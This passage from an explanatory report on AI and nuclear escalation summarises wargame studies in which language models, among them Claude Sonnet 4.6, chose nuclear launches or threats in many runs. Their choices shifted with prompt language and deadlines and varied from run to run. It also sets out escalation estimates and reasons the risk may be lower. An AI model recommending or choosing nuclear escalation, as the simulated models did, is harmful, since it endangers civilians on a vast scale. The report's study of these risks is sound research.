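| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country towards a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

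Some of the difference arises because one rate is per answer and the other is per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the pressure and rewards built into the games.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent wrote the prompt in English and in 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. In a contest the model was already winning, an extra instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that, on average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10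 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference could reflect the two countries' doctrines, a bias in the training data or both.

### From a simulated choice to real advice

Nobody running these experiments proposes to give a language model control of nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about his games, Payne expects models to support human strategists and to influence combat decisions at lower levels of escalation. RAND pointed out in 2018 that AI could advise people on escalation without being connected to the launchers. James Johnson (2020) thinks such advice would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if it replaced human empathy and intuition.

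The effect of an adviser depends on three things. Let h be the chance that a government would take an escalatory step without AI, m the chance that the model recommends it, and w the weight that leaders give to the model. A simple estimate of the chance with AI is

p = (1 − w)·h + w·m

If leaders without AI would escalate 5 per cent of the time (h), the model recommends escalation 15 per cent of the time (m), and its advice has a weight of one third in the decision (w), the chance of escalation rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. If h is 20 per cent, the same AI model lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. The experiments mostly measure m. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues do, but their scenario has no nuclear options. None of these experiments measures w, which would depend on how far leaders trusted the machine and on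 automation bias, as in Gaza.

Models can also give inconsistent advice. In the CSIS test, they gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once, and might show a minister only that answer. Jensen and colleagues therefore advise testers to repeat questions and report how often the answers agree. Governments would need the same rule for staff who use the software.

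### From small wars to a great-power war

The experiments begin with a crisis between rivals, but current wars might lead to such a crisis in the first place. Kempkey and colleagues break this path into four factors:

small-war rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

"Small war" here means any war not between great powers. The second factor is the share of these wars in which great powers back opposing sides. The third is the share of those in which dangerous pressure builds up between the great powers. The last is the share of those that nobody defuses.

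Suppose two small wars begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, dangerous pressure follows in 20 per cent of those, and leaders defuse 95 per cent of the dangerous cases. That gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002 great-power wars a year, or one every 500 years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. The paper calls the result a probability, but it is an expected frequency because the first factor is a rate. Leaving out that factor gives the chance that one particular small war leads to a great-power war, which is 0.1 per cent.

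Suppose that AI makes it cheaper to back a proxy and leaves less time for diplomacy. Involvement rises to 15 per cent, escalation rises to 30 per cent, and leaders defuse only 90 per cent of the dangerous cases. The frequency becomes 0.009 a year, 4.5 times as high. The fall in de-escalation from 95 to 90 per cent contributes most to the increase because it doubles the share of cases that leaders fail to defuse.

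The factors may also offset each other. States often use proxies so they can deny involvement and avoid a direct clash. If AI raised involvement by half but better deniability cut escalation by a third, the result would not change.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War proxy wars were dangerous even though none became a superpower war. They cite the false alarms and a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, where the promise failed to prevent escalation 41 per cent of the time. But officers dismissed the false alarms, and many of the 58 cases predate nuclear weapons. Neither piece of evidence shows how often a proxy war came close to becoming a superpower war. The absence of a superpower war is equally consistent with strong pressure to escalate and excellent crisis management, or with weak pressure and ordinary management.

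The paper expresses more confidence in the direction of the effect than in its size, which may be small. It also warns that treating its pathways as separate might count the same danger twice, because they share a cause, the spread of AI weapons.

Governments do not know whether weapons that use AI favour attack or defence. If they believe that AI helps the attacker, each has a reason to strike first. If it helps the defender, as the losses of armoured vehicles in Ukraine suggest, waiting is safer and an arms race is less dangerous. The answer could differ between land and sea, or change with the next generation of weapons.

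### Reasons the risk may be lower

Better information could help leaders avoid mistakes. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence in space by helping officials assess threats faster and more accurately. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten to confirm that it is real, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Software that cut the analysis to two minutes would give them 28. The benefit disappears if leaders use the speed to act sooner, or if the software is wrong and nobody has time to notice.

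Very good information can also be destabilising. A government that protects its nuclear missiles by hiding them might feel pressure to use them early in a war if its enemy's software became able to find them. AI that tracks mobile launchers could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even though AI that recognises false alarms should make it safer.

Cheap defensive drones could also lower the risk by making a quick victory less likely. A leader who expects an invasion to stall has less reason to begin one. This argument is weaker once fighting has started, because a stalled attacker may widen the war to avoid defeat, as the models often did in Payne's games with deadlines.

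Real leaders showed more restraint after Spiderweb and in the India–Pakistan fighting than many simulated ones, though they also had more time to decide. Forecasts of how soon machines will eliminate that extra time deserve caution. Even Burgess Laird, who had co-written RAND's report on the war game, complained in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on the debate.

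Governments can also decide how much to delegate to AI. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These statements cover the final decision to launch, but not the software that might alert a leader to an attack or draw up possible responses.
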